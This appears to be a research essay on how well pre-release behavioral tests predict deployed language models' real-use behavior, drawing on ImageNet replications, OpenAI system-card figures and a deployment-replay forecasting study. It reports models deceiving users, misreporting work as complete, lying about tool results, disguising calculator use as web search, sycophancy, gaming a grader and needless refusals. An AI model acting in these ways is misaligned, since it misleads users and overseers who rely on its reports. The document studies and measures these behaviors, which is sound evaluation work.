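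A model that starts near the good end of the scale leaves little room to measure improvement but makes deterioration easier to detect. With reasoning on, Kaplan's Qwen model gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, and Kaplan could detect a decline of about 3 points with 30 questions. With reasoning off, it did so about 85% of the time and its answers varied more, so a change had to reach 6.5 to 8 points to be detectable. Kaplan also had a judge rate the replies from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct advice got a 7, so the ratings had almost no room to rise. Kaplan recommends writing questions on which the model starts away from both ends of the scale.

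### The ImageNet replication

The best-known evidence that comparisons can stay accurate when absolute scores don't comes from research on image classifiers. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and for most of the 2010s research groups competed to classify its images into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of competition on the same test images had inflated the scores. They built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs of a similar age from the same website and paid online workers to check the labels.

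Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed. AlexNet, from 2012, was 64th on both tests. The few changes at the top were among classifiers with nearly equal scores. The first-placed classifier fell to third and the fourth rose to first, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

The differences in accuracy between classifiers also stayed about the same, but the ratios of their error rates changed. AlexNet's accuracy was 26.4 points below that of the original leader on the old test and 28.2 points below it on the new one. Its error rate was 2.5 times the leader's on the old test but only 2.0 times on the new one. The new test added roughly the same amount to each classifier's error rate. People who report behavioral evaluations often quote ratios of failure rates, which this kind of error distorts.

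The absolute scores depended heavily on small choices. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only the share of workers who had to agree that an image belonged to its category. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets, about as much as the whole range among neural networks developed after AlexNet. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found that the replication's matching procedure introduced bias. Judgments from a handful of workers give only a rough measure of how recognizable an image is, so some images appeared to match the originals by chance.

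To illustrate how order can survive a drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues describe a simple model. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a classifier's accuracy is

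$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A harder test has a larger $\mu$, which lowers every classifier's accuracy but can't change their order. They stress that this is not meant as the true explanation. The order stays the same because each classifier is described by a single skill score, so a classifier with a higher score is better on every image. In the worked example above, the old model is better on ordinary prompts and the new one is better on hard prompts, which a single skill score can't represent.

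Even in this model, the ratio of failure rates on a hard test does not carry over to easy everyday use. If difficulty varies equally in both, an improvement that cuts failures from 50% to 31% on the test would cut them from 0.1% to about 0.017% in use, a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's deception figures for o3 and gpt-5-thinking show the opposite pattern, with a larger improvement on the difficult tests than in representative conversations. This may be because OpenAI had worked hardest on the situations those tests cover.

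### When the pattern breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity well beyond ImageNet, including in satellite images and wildlife photographs. They plotted classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, using a scale based on the normal curve. For 219 ImageNet classifiers, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation.

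They also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a dataset for training classifiers to detect tumors in tissue samples and testing them on samples from a new hospital. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. Ranking classifiers by their accuracy at the original hospitals was therefore almost useless for predicting which would work elsewhere.

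Sometimes the classifier that does better on the original test does worse on the new one. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize an animal partly by its usual background, which helps until the backgrounds change. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed them by comparing too narrow a range of classifiers, such as ones trained for a fixed length of time. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make scores on the two tests negatively correlated.

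A strong overall trend can also conceal reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found groups of images, sometimes more than half of a set, on which classifiers with higher original accuracy did worse. In one example from that work, described in MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. Because the method looks for such groups, it shows that they exist but not how often a user would meet one. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the overall trend itself to test sets that leave out the harmful kind of change.

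Other evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than absolute rates. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, with 1,000 unrelated categories and noisy labels from the web. They trained nine well-known classifier designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the worst on both datasets. But because they retrained every classifier on the new data, the result is evidence about which designs work well, and only weak evidence about how a finished model will behave in a new setting. They warn against extending the result to other uses of benchmarks. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) reviewed the research and concluded that ImageNet supports claims about which classifiers are better, but not about their absolute error rates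 on other image tasks.

This history gives weaker support for comparing failure rates in behavioral evaluations. Researchers built image classifiers to be better at one task, so a single skill score describes them fairly well. Unwanted behavior seems less uniform. PropensityBench found that capability and safe behavior are largely unrelated, so a more skilled model won't necessarily behave better on every kind of prompt. Developers also train against the failures their tests reveal, which can reduce those failures while leaving others unchanged or making them more common. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 over-refuses more than Sonnet 4.6, but on a test with only malicious cyber requests it would simply have looked better.

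## Cases where test results can be set beside real use

When a developer publishes both test results and a measurement from real use for the same release, the pair offers more direct evidence than image classifiers do. OpenAI has published the fullest pairs. The table shows five of them, each for a behavior that OpenAI had trained the new model to show less.

| Behavior | Old and new model | Change on tests | Change in real use |
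|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-4o, gpt-5-main | down 64% | down 69% (free users), 75% (paid users) |
| Deception | o3, gpt-5-thinking | down 64%, 82% and 90% | down 56% |
| Bad responses to signs of psychosis or mania | GPT-5 of August and October 2025 | down 90% | down 65% |
| Bad responses about self-harm or suicide | same | down 61% | down 65% |
| Encouraging emotional reliance on the model | same | down 95% | down about 80% |

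The tests and real use showed change in the same direction in all five cases. The changes were similar in size for sycophancy and self-harm, but the other three improvements were larger in the tests than in real use.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o, on a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could draw out a bad response. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a factor of 2.8. In an early A/B test, where some users got the new model and others kept the old one, sycophancy fell by a factor of 3.2 among free users and 4 among paid users, so the offline test slightly understated the improvement. OpenAI published only the relative changes in real use, so the absolute rates can't be compared.

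OpenAI had also used the sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to score well with the grader without becoming less sycophantic in conversations unlike those it trained on. The drop in sycophancy in live traffic is evidence against that, but it is weaker evidence if the same grader scored the live responses, because the model could score well there for the same reason. OpenAI doesn't specify in the system card which grader it used.

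### Deception in GPT-5

Deception probably fell more on the tests than in representative conversations because of how OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. These tasks included the three situations that the tests cover. Models can deceive in other ways in ordinary conversations, and gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one of these ways. It more often left out citations that its instructions required, though in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

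OpenAI also ran AbstentionBench, a benchmark by outside researchers that checks whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. o3 declined 44% of the questions it should have and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%, so failures fell by only 16%. The improvement therefore ranged from 16% to 90% depending on the test, and a reader could not have known from the test results alone that the improvement in representative conversations was 56%.

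The three deception tests overstated o3's deception rate in representative conversations by a factor of 10 to 18, but gpt-5-thinking's by only 4 to 8. Because the size of the error depends on the model, it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. Here the tests exaggerated the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking but got its direction right.

Factual errors vary in a similar way, although they depend on knowledge as well as propensity. On prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. The reduction was more than 80% on public benchmarks that ask for long factual answers, and 13% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions. On the same representative prompts, the reduction was 78% when measured by the share of responses with at least one major error.

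### Conversations with people in distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version's test scores with those of the August version. Failure rates fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on the mental-health test and from 49.3% to 2.4% on the emotional-reliance test. On two other tests in the addendum, both about self-harm, failures fell by 47% and 44%. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reported that the failure rate on a test of self-harm and suicide conversations fell from 23% to 9%.

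The tests correctly showed that emotional reliance had improved most. But they showed larger reductions than OpenAI estimated in real use, tenfold rather than threefold for mental health and twentyfold rather than fivefold for emotional reliance.

One likely cause is that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, which inflates the old model's failure rate more than the new one's. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of real prompts, and the new model fails on half of the prompts that the old one fails on. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails half the time. The test shows a 50% improvement even though both models fail equally often in real use.

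The levels on these tests were also unstable. Two weeks after the earlier addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) put the August model's failure rate on emotional reliance at 31.2% instead of 49.3%. The October model's rate also fell, from 2.4% to 1.4%, so the improvement was about 95% in both versions. This fits the comparative view, which predicts that changing the test will shift both rates but barely change their ratio. The ratio was repeatable, but the improvement estimated from real use was still only 80%.

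The real-use figures are also imperfect, because neither reflects only a change in how the model responds to a typical user. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, and the 65% figure for mental health refers to challenging conversations in production traffic.

Clinicians, working independently of OpenAI's automated graders, rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The sizes of these reductions aren't comparable with the other figures, which use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, but both sets of figures show an improvement.

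### How much the agreement shows

Someone who ran no tests and assumed that every announced fix had worked would also have got all five directions right. OpenAI had trained each of these models against the behavior it then measured. Such training usually lowers the behavior to some extent everywhere, so even a crude test will get the direction right.

OpenAI also chose which comparisons to publish, and a developer has little reason to announce a fix that failed. OpenAI's November 2025 addendum for GPT-5.1 contains no deception results. In December, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking had been deceptive in 7.7% of production traffic. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 1.6%, which OpenAI described as slightly lower than GPT-5's. Deception in real use had therefore risen several-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reported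 the higher rate in the card for the next model, after the rate had fallen again.

Better evidence comes from releases in which some results got worse, because there the assumption that everything improved would have been wrong.

### Releases in which tests and real use disagreed

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case. OpenAI measured deception in a large sample of traffic from a pre-release A/B test and on five sets of test prompts.

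| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% | down 79% |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception in ChatGPT before | 11.8% | 5.4% | down 54% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% | down 3% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% | up 45% |
| Questions about a missing chart, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% | up 58% |
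| Questions about a missing chart, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% | up 159% |

Someone who saw only the last three rows would conclude that GPT-5.2 was more deceptive. The test modeled on real ChatGPT traffic came closest to the change in real use.

OpenAI investigated the tests where GPT-5.2's results got worse. Some of the chart questions demanded a fixed format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 complied instead of pointing out that there was no chart. The strict format can't fully explain the increase, since failures also rose when the format was lenient. On some of the coding tasks, the request didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI called this unintended but arguably benign, because the model was making a good-faith attempt and not falsely claiming success. If so, part of the increase on the coding test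 came from counting honest attempts as deception. The increase on the chart questions looks more like a real fault, but in a situation too rare to raise the overall rate.

Dividing each test rate by the rate in real use shows how much the tests' error changed from model to model. The last row uses the lenient format for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Test rate divided by rate in real use | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
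|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Missing charts | 18 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 34 |

The first two columns come from the August 2025 system card and the last two from the December one, and OpenAI may have changed the tests or the deception monitor in between. But the factors also differ widely within the December card. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, deception in real use fell by a factor of 4.8, but the coding test's rate rose because the factor by which it overstated real use grew sevenfold. The test therefore got the direction of change wrong even though the real improvement was large. Predicting the absolute rate was no easier. Dividing GPT-5.2's coding result by GPT-5.1's factor of 2.3 would have predicted deception in 11% of real responses, seven times the measured rate.

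The GPT-5.1 addendum allows six more comparisons, because OpenAI described early A/B measurements for the three kinds of sensitive conversation. The baselines are the October version of GPT-5 Instant and the original GPT-5 Thinking. One self-harm test covers conversations about intent, and the other covers requests for instructions.

| Model and topic | Failure rate on the test, old to new | Early measurement in real use |
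|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | 5.6% to 11.7% | slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% to 5.5% | worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, self-harm | 10.7% to 9.1%; 5.7% to 5.0% | no change |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | 53.4% to 31.6% | slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | 18.8% to 21.5% | better, high confidence |
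| GPT-5.1 Thinking, self-harm | 4.1% to 4.2%; 2.1% to 5.0% | better, low confidence |

The test and real use changed in the same direction in two rows and in opposite directions in three. In the remaining row, real use showed no change. Most of the real-use results are weak evidence because bad responses are very rare and the A/B tests were small. The only one that OpenAI reported with high confidence went in the opposite direction from the test. However, the test change in that row was small, and may be noise. OpenAI called it a slight regression.

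OpenAI's explanation is that the two methods measure different things. The test conversations are close to a worst case, since they are typically very long and include bad replies from earlier models. Live measurements also reflect changes in how users behave with the new model. Both points are plausible, and they are reasons not to treat a small change on the test as a change for users.

The pattern recurred in March 2026. In OpenAI's tests with simulated adversarial users, the failure rate on emotional reliance fell from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.5% with GPT-5.4. But Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 responses. The failure rate on mental health also fell on the test and rose in real use, though by less. The rate on self-harm fell in both.

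### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known failure of pre-release testing for sycophancy came before all of these comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

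OpenAI thinks the problem came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive. It has since said that releasing the model was the wrong decision and has added sycophancy tests to its release process.

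This episode is weak evidence against comparing models, because OpenAI did not compare the two versions on sycophancy. A test of sycophancy might well have shown the increase. OpenAI wrongly inferred from good results on the behaviors it did measure that the model behaved well in general.

OpenAI's A/B test with a small group of real users did not reveal the problem in time either. The users seemed to like the update, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. People often enjoy flattery, so these measures could have favored the more sycophantic version. Data from real use can expose a behavior only if someone grades the responses for it.

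### Claude and sycophancy

Anthropic has published rates of sycophancy in real use, but no matching test results. In its study of personal guidance, it found sycophancy in 18% of real conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. People pushed back most often when discussing relationships.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations with the same kinds of pushback and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. In the stress test that starts from earlier models' sycophantic replies, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. It also improved in other areas of guidance, which suggests that the training generalized beyond the situations it covered.

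The study has no sycophancy rate for Opus 4.7 in real use. If the 25% rate in relationship conversations also halved, it would now be about 12%, but there is little reason to expect the same ratio, since reductions in real use in the OpenAI cases ranged from somewhat larger than the test result to much smaller. Anthropic could measure the rate in real use by running the same classifier on a new sample of conversations with Opus 4.7. Anthropic cautions that many things change between model generations, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

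### Needless refusals

Published pairs of test and real-use results are hardest to find for needless refusal. OpenAI's tests of disallowed content count only unsafe responses. Williams and colleagues track 20 behaviors in real use, including helping with violent and nonviolent crimes, but refusing harmless requests is not one of them. The closest behavior they track is asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. Anthropic's comparison of the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 gives the direction of the difference but no rates.

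A cybersecurity evaluation in the GPT-5.2 system card comes closest to pairing test results with real use. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should be as helpful as possible with cybersecurity education but withhold practical help with attacks. OpenAI measured how often three models complied with this policy, on production traffic and on synthetic data.

| Responses that broke the cybersecurity policy | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
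|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4% |
| Synthetic data | 5.9% | 7.0% | 0.7% |

The synthetic data correctly showed whether failures rose or fell with both releases, including the one that raised them. Unusually, it was easier than the production data and understated every failure rate, by a factor that grew from 1.7 to almost 5. But OpenAI does not separate harmful help from needless refusal in these figures, so they can't show whether either error became more common as the total fell. OpenAI mentions only that answers to harmless cybersecurity requests became very slightly less concrete.

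That loss of detail points to a difficulty in measuring how often deployed models refuse needlessly. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give as much safe help as they can instead of either complying fully or refusing outright. A model can now be too cautious without refusing, by leaving harmless details out of an otherwise helpful answer. A grader that counted only outright refusals would miss this, and one that looked for missing details would have to judge whether the request was harmless and how much a good answer should have included.

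## Forecasting direction and level by replaying real conversations

OpenAI built most of the tests in the previous section to find failures or check a repair. Williams and colleagues built one to predict how a model would behave after release. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 unwanted behaviors in ChatGPT, then measured how often it did. They also ran the same exercise retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because they published rates for both the old and the new model each time, their results also show whether a change in a rate is easier to forecast than the rate itself.

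### The method and the data

In deployment simulation, researchers sample real conversations and have the unreleased model write the next replies in an environment that imitates the real product and its tools. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any new kinds, finalize the grader's instructions for each behavior, and count how often each one occurs. After release, they repeat the count on real replies.

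The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The rate of a behavior is $r(X \to Y)$ when model $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ when $X$ is in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$, which uses conversations with GPT-5.2 because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

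The study draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, API traffic, and any conversation with an attached file.

Eleven of the 20 behaviors concern content, such as harassment, hate and sexual material. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts, misstating what a tool returned, or falsely claiming to have finished work. The list has no general item for sycophancy, but one item covers a dangerous form of it, reinforcing a user's delusions.

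### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, recording their predictions and statistical tests before they saw the outcome so that they couldn't adjust either to fit. They expected replay to forecast rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, and better than OpenAI's challenging prompts. They also expected no new kind of misbehavior above a rate of about 0.003%.

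The team filed the first version on March 6, 2026, and describes it as preceding the release, although OpenAI dates the model's system card March 5. The order hardly matters, because the team measured the outcomes on traffic from March 12 to 26. On April 20 it filed new forecasts from an improved replay environment, without changing the behaviors, hypotheses or tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the April forecasts were blind to the results, although they were made after the release.

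After looking, the team found two mistakes. One was in the estimates from challenging prompts, and correcting it improved those estimates. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

| Forecasts | Replay against no change | Replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
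| March 6 | better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20 | better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least as favorable to replay as the one observed if neither method were better. The strongest result, with a p-value of 0.006, depended partly on the mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates. The corrected p-value, 0.047, is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not count it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

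The improved environment did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the system card's forecast was about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, and the April forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4. OpenAI had expected the real rate to be lower than the system card's forecast.

### Direction

OpenAI's challenging prompts cover nine of the content behaviors, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. Replay predicts a rise in a behavior if the new model shows it more often than the old model when both continue real conversations. The challenging prompts predict a rise if the new model has a higher failure rate on them than the old model.

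| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Replay right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| By less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. In five of those 13 comparisons, replay was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 16.

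Three of the five involve the same behavior, promoting or assisting extremism. None of the models failed on any of OpenAI's challenging prompts about extremism, so each comparison was a tie at zero, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Counting these ties as misses is fair, because they would have given a developer no warning. But the test missed these changes because it wasn't sensitive enough, and a larger or harder set of prompts might have fixed that. In the ten comparisons where the challenging prompts did show a difference, they got the direction right in seven, and replay got it right in nine.

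In the other three misses, test failures and the real rate moved in opposite directions. Two concern help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, test failures rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, test failures rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the real rate fell by more than a third. The third miss, which replay also missed, is sexual content in GPT-5.2, where test failures fell from 6.6% to 3.9% while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

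For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. Some of these changes barely have a direction to predict. The rate of graphic violence, for example, went from 11.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 11.4 with GPT-5.2.

Across all 20 behaviors, including those that the challenging prompts don't cover, replay predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

### Level

The figures for GPT-5 show how far failure rates on challenging prompts are from the rates in real use, and how much the gap varies.

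| Behavior | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1% | 32.0 | 750 |
| Hate | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,030 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% | 7.7 | 1,180 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% | 69.4 | 78 |
| Help with violent crime | 1.8% | 35.2 | 51 |

GPT-5 produced hate more than twice as often as sexual content on the test, but in real use it produced sexual content six times as often as hate. A developer who used the test to decide which of the two was more common would have picked the wrong one. The gap between test and real-use rates also varied by model. For hate, the test rate was about 1,000 times the real rate with GPT-5, 120 times with GPT-5.2 and 150 times with GPT-5.4. To make the comparison with replay fairer, Williams and colleagues first converted the results from the challenging prompts into real-use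 rates, using a formula fitted to earlier releases.

OpenAI's summary of its own research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 for the replay forecasts. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 1 would mean that the plotted points lay on a straight line.

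That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who knows only which behaviors are common and which are rare would also get a high one. Inventing facts is about 70 times as common as promoting extremism in GPT-5.4's real traffic, while the rate of any one behavior rarely changes by more than a factor of 3 between releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. A correlation is also unaffected by any error common to all the forecasts, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

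Comparing the changes is more revealing. The changes that replay forecast from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the real changes, again on a logarithmic scale. The correlation rises to about 0.7 if one very bad forecast, for a behavior called calculator hacking, is excluded.

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
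| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misreporting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The real rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and a forecast of no change would have missed the entire increase.

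### The forecast that nothing changes

Overall, replay did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The preregistered test scores a forecast rate $p$ against $K$ failures in $N$ real replies by

$$-\frac{K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)}{N},$$

which is smaller the less surprising the outcome is under the forecast. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average.

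Common behaviors dominate this average because the same proportional error counts for more when there are more failures. Replay lost most on fabricated facts and gained almost exactly as much on lying about tools. It would have come out ahead on average if fabricated facts had been excluded, and would have done much worse if lying about tools had been. The overall result is therefore closer to inconclusive than to showing that replay is no better.

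The two methods are also close on multiplicative error, which treats rare and common behaviors alike. For GPT-5.4, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. Replay was off by more than a factor of 2 on fewer behaviors than the no-change assumption (five versus seven), but its worst error was larger (a factor of 21 versus 5).

Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 behaviors whose real rates changed by at least 1.5 times, since those are the changes a developer most needs to know about. Replay came closer than the no-change assumption on eight of them. But this selection puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, because it includes only behaviors where that assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. On the other nine behaviors, where the assumption is off by less than that, replay was closer on only three.

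Before release, a developer has only the forecasts to indicate which rates will change a lot. For eight behaviors, the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction for five of them. The other three were harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, whose rates were forecast to fall but rose.

### Whether changes are easier to forecast than levels

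If replay has a steady bias, comparing two replays should remove it. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 seem biased, since eight of the eleven for disallowed content and sensitive conversations were too low and two were too high. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5, far below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 but close to the 37.6 that GPT-5.2 scored when it continued the same kind of conversation in the same environment. The real rate rose by 13%, so the near-zero change between the two replays was a better forecast than the large fall from GPT-5.2's real rate.

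Over all 27 comparisons, though, the benefit was small. The published rates show that the forecast level was off by a median factor of about 1.6, and the ratio between two replays by about 1.4. The ratio was more accurate in only about half the comparisons. The direction was correct for 12 of 13 large changes and 20 of 27 changes overall, whether each forecast was compared with the old model's real rate or with its replay.

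This is what one would expect from representative prompts, which have little bias to cancel.

The challenging prompts did worse at ratios. In the 24 comparisons other than extremism, the ratio between two models' test rates was off by a median factor of 1.8, compared with 1.3 for replay and 1.3 for assuming no change. Using these prompts to estimate the size of an improvement in real use would therefore typically have been less accurate than assuming no change. That is hard to reconcile with the comparative view, at least for ratios. The results on direction support the view better, since a test that shows the right sign seven times in ten is of some use.

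### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found it, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, which the researchers found in retrospect.

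The audit of real traffic found no new behaviors for GPT-5.4. The 0.003% threshold in the third hypothesis depends on the audit's sensitivity, which the researchers assume is high enough to catch any new behavior that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and rarely fewer than ten. If the audit can miss a behavior that appears ten times, the threshold is no longer guaranteed.

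Finding calculator hacking turned out to be easier than forecasting its rate. Replay predicted that it would become more than six times rarer in GPT-5.4, and it became three times as common. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own users' conversations. This splits the error of any forecast into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}.$$

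The numerator and denominator of the first factor on the right use the same model and conversations, so any difference between them comes from the replay environment. In the second factor, they use the same model and environment and differ only in the conversations. These two effects can partly cancel if the environment makes a behavior look too rare and the older conversations make it look too common.

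The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since changed. Replays also have to imitate tools whose results depend on the outside world, which is harder to fix.

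This is better for forecasting than the reverse would have been, because a developer can improve its replay environment but can't know in advance how people will use an unreleased model. It can also test the environment before a release by having the current model continue its own conversations.

### Drift within a release

A behavior may not have a single deployment rate to forecast. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the earlier models and found that, for the median behavior, the rate varied more during one model's release than it changed from one model to the next. Among the quarter of behaviors that varied most, the changes between models were larger.

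Some of the weekly variation comes from the product as well as from users, because OpenAI updates a model's standing instructions and makes other adjustments while the model is in use.

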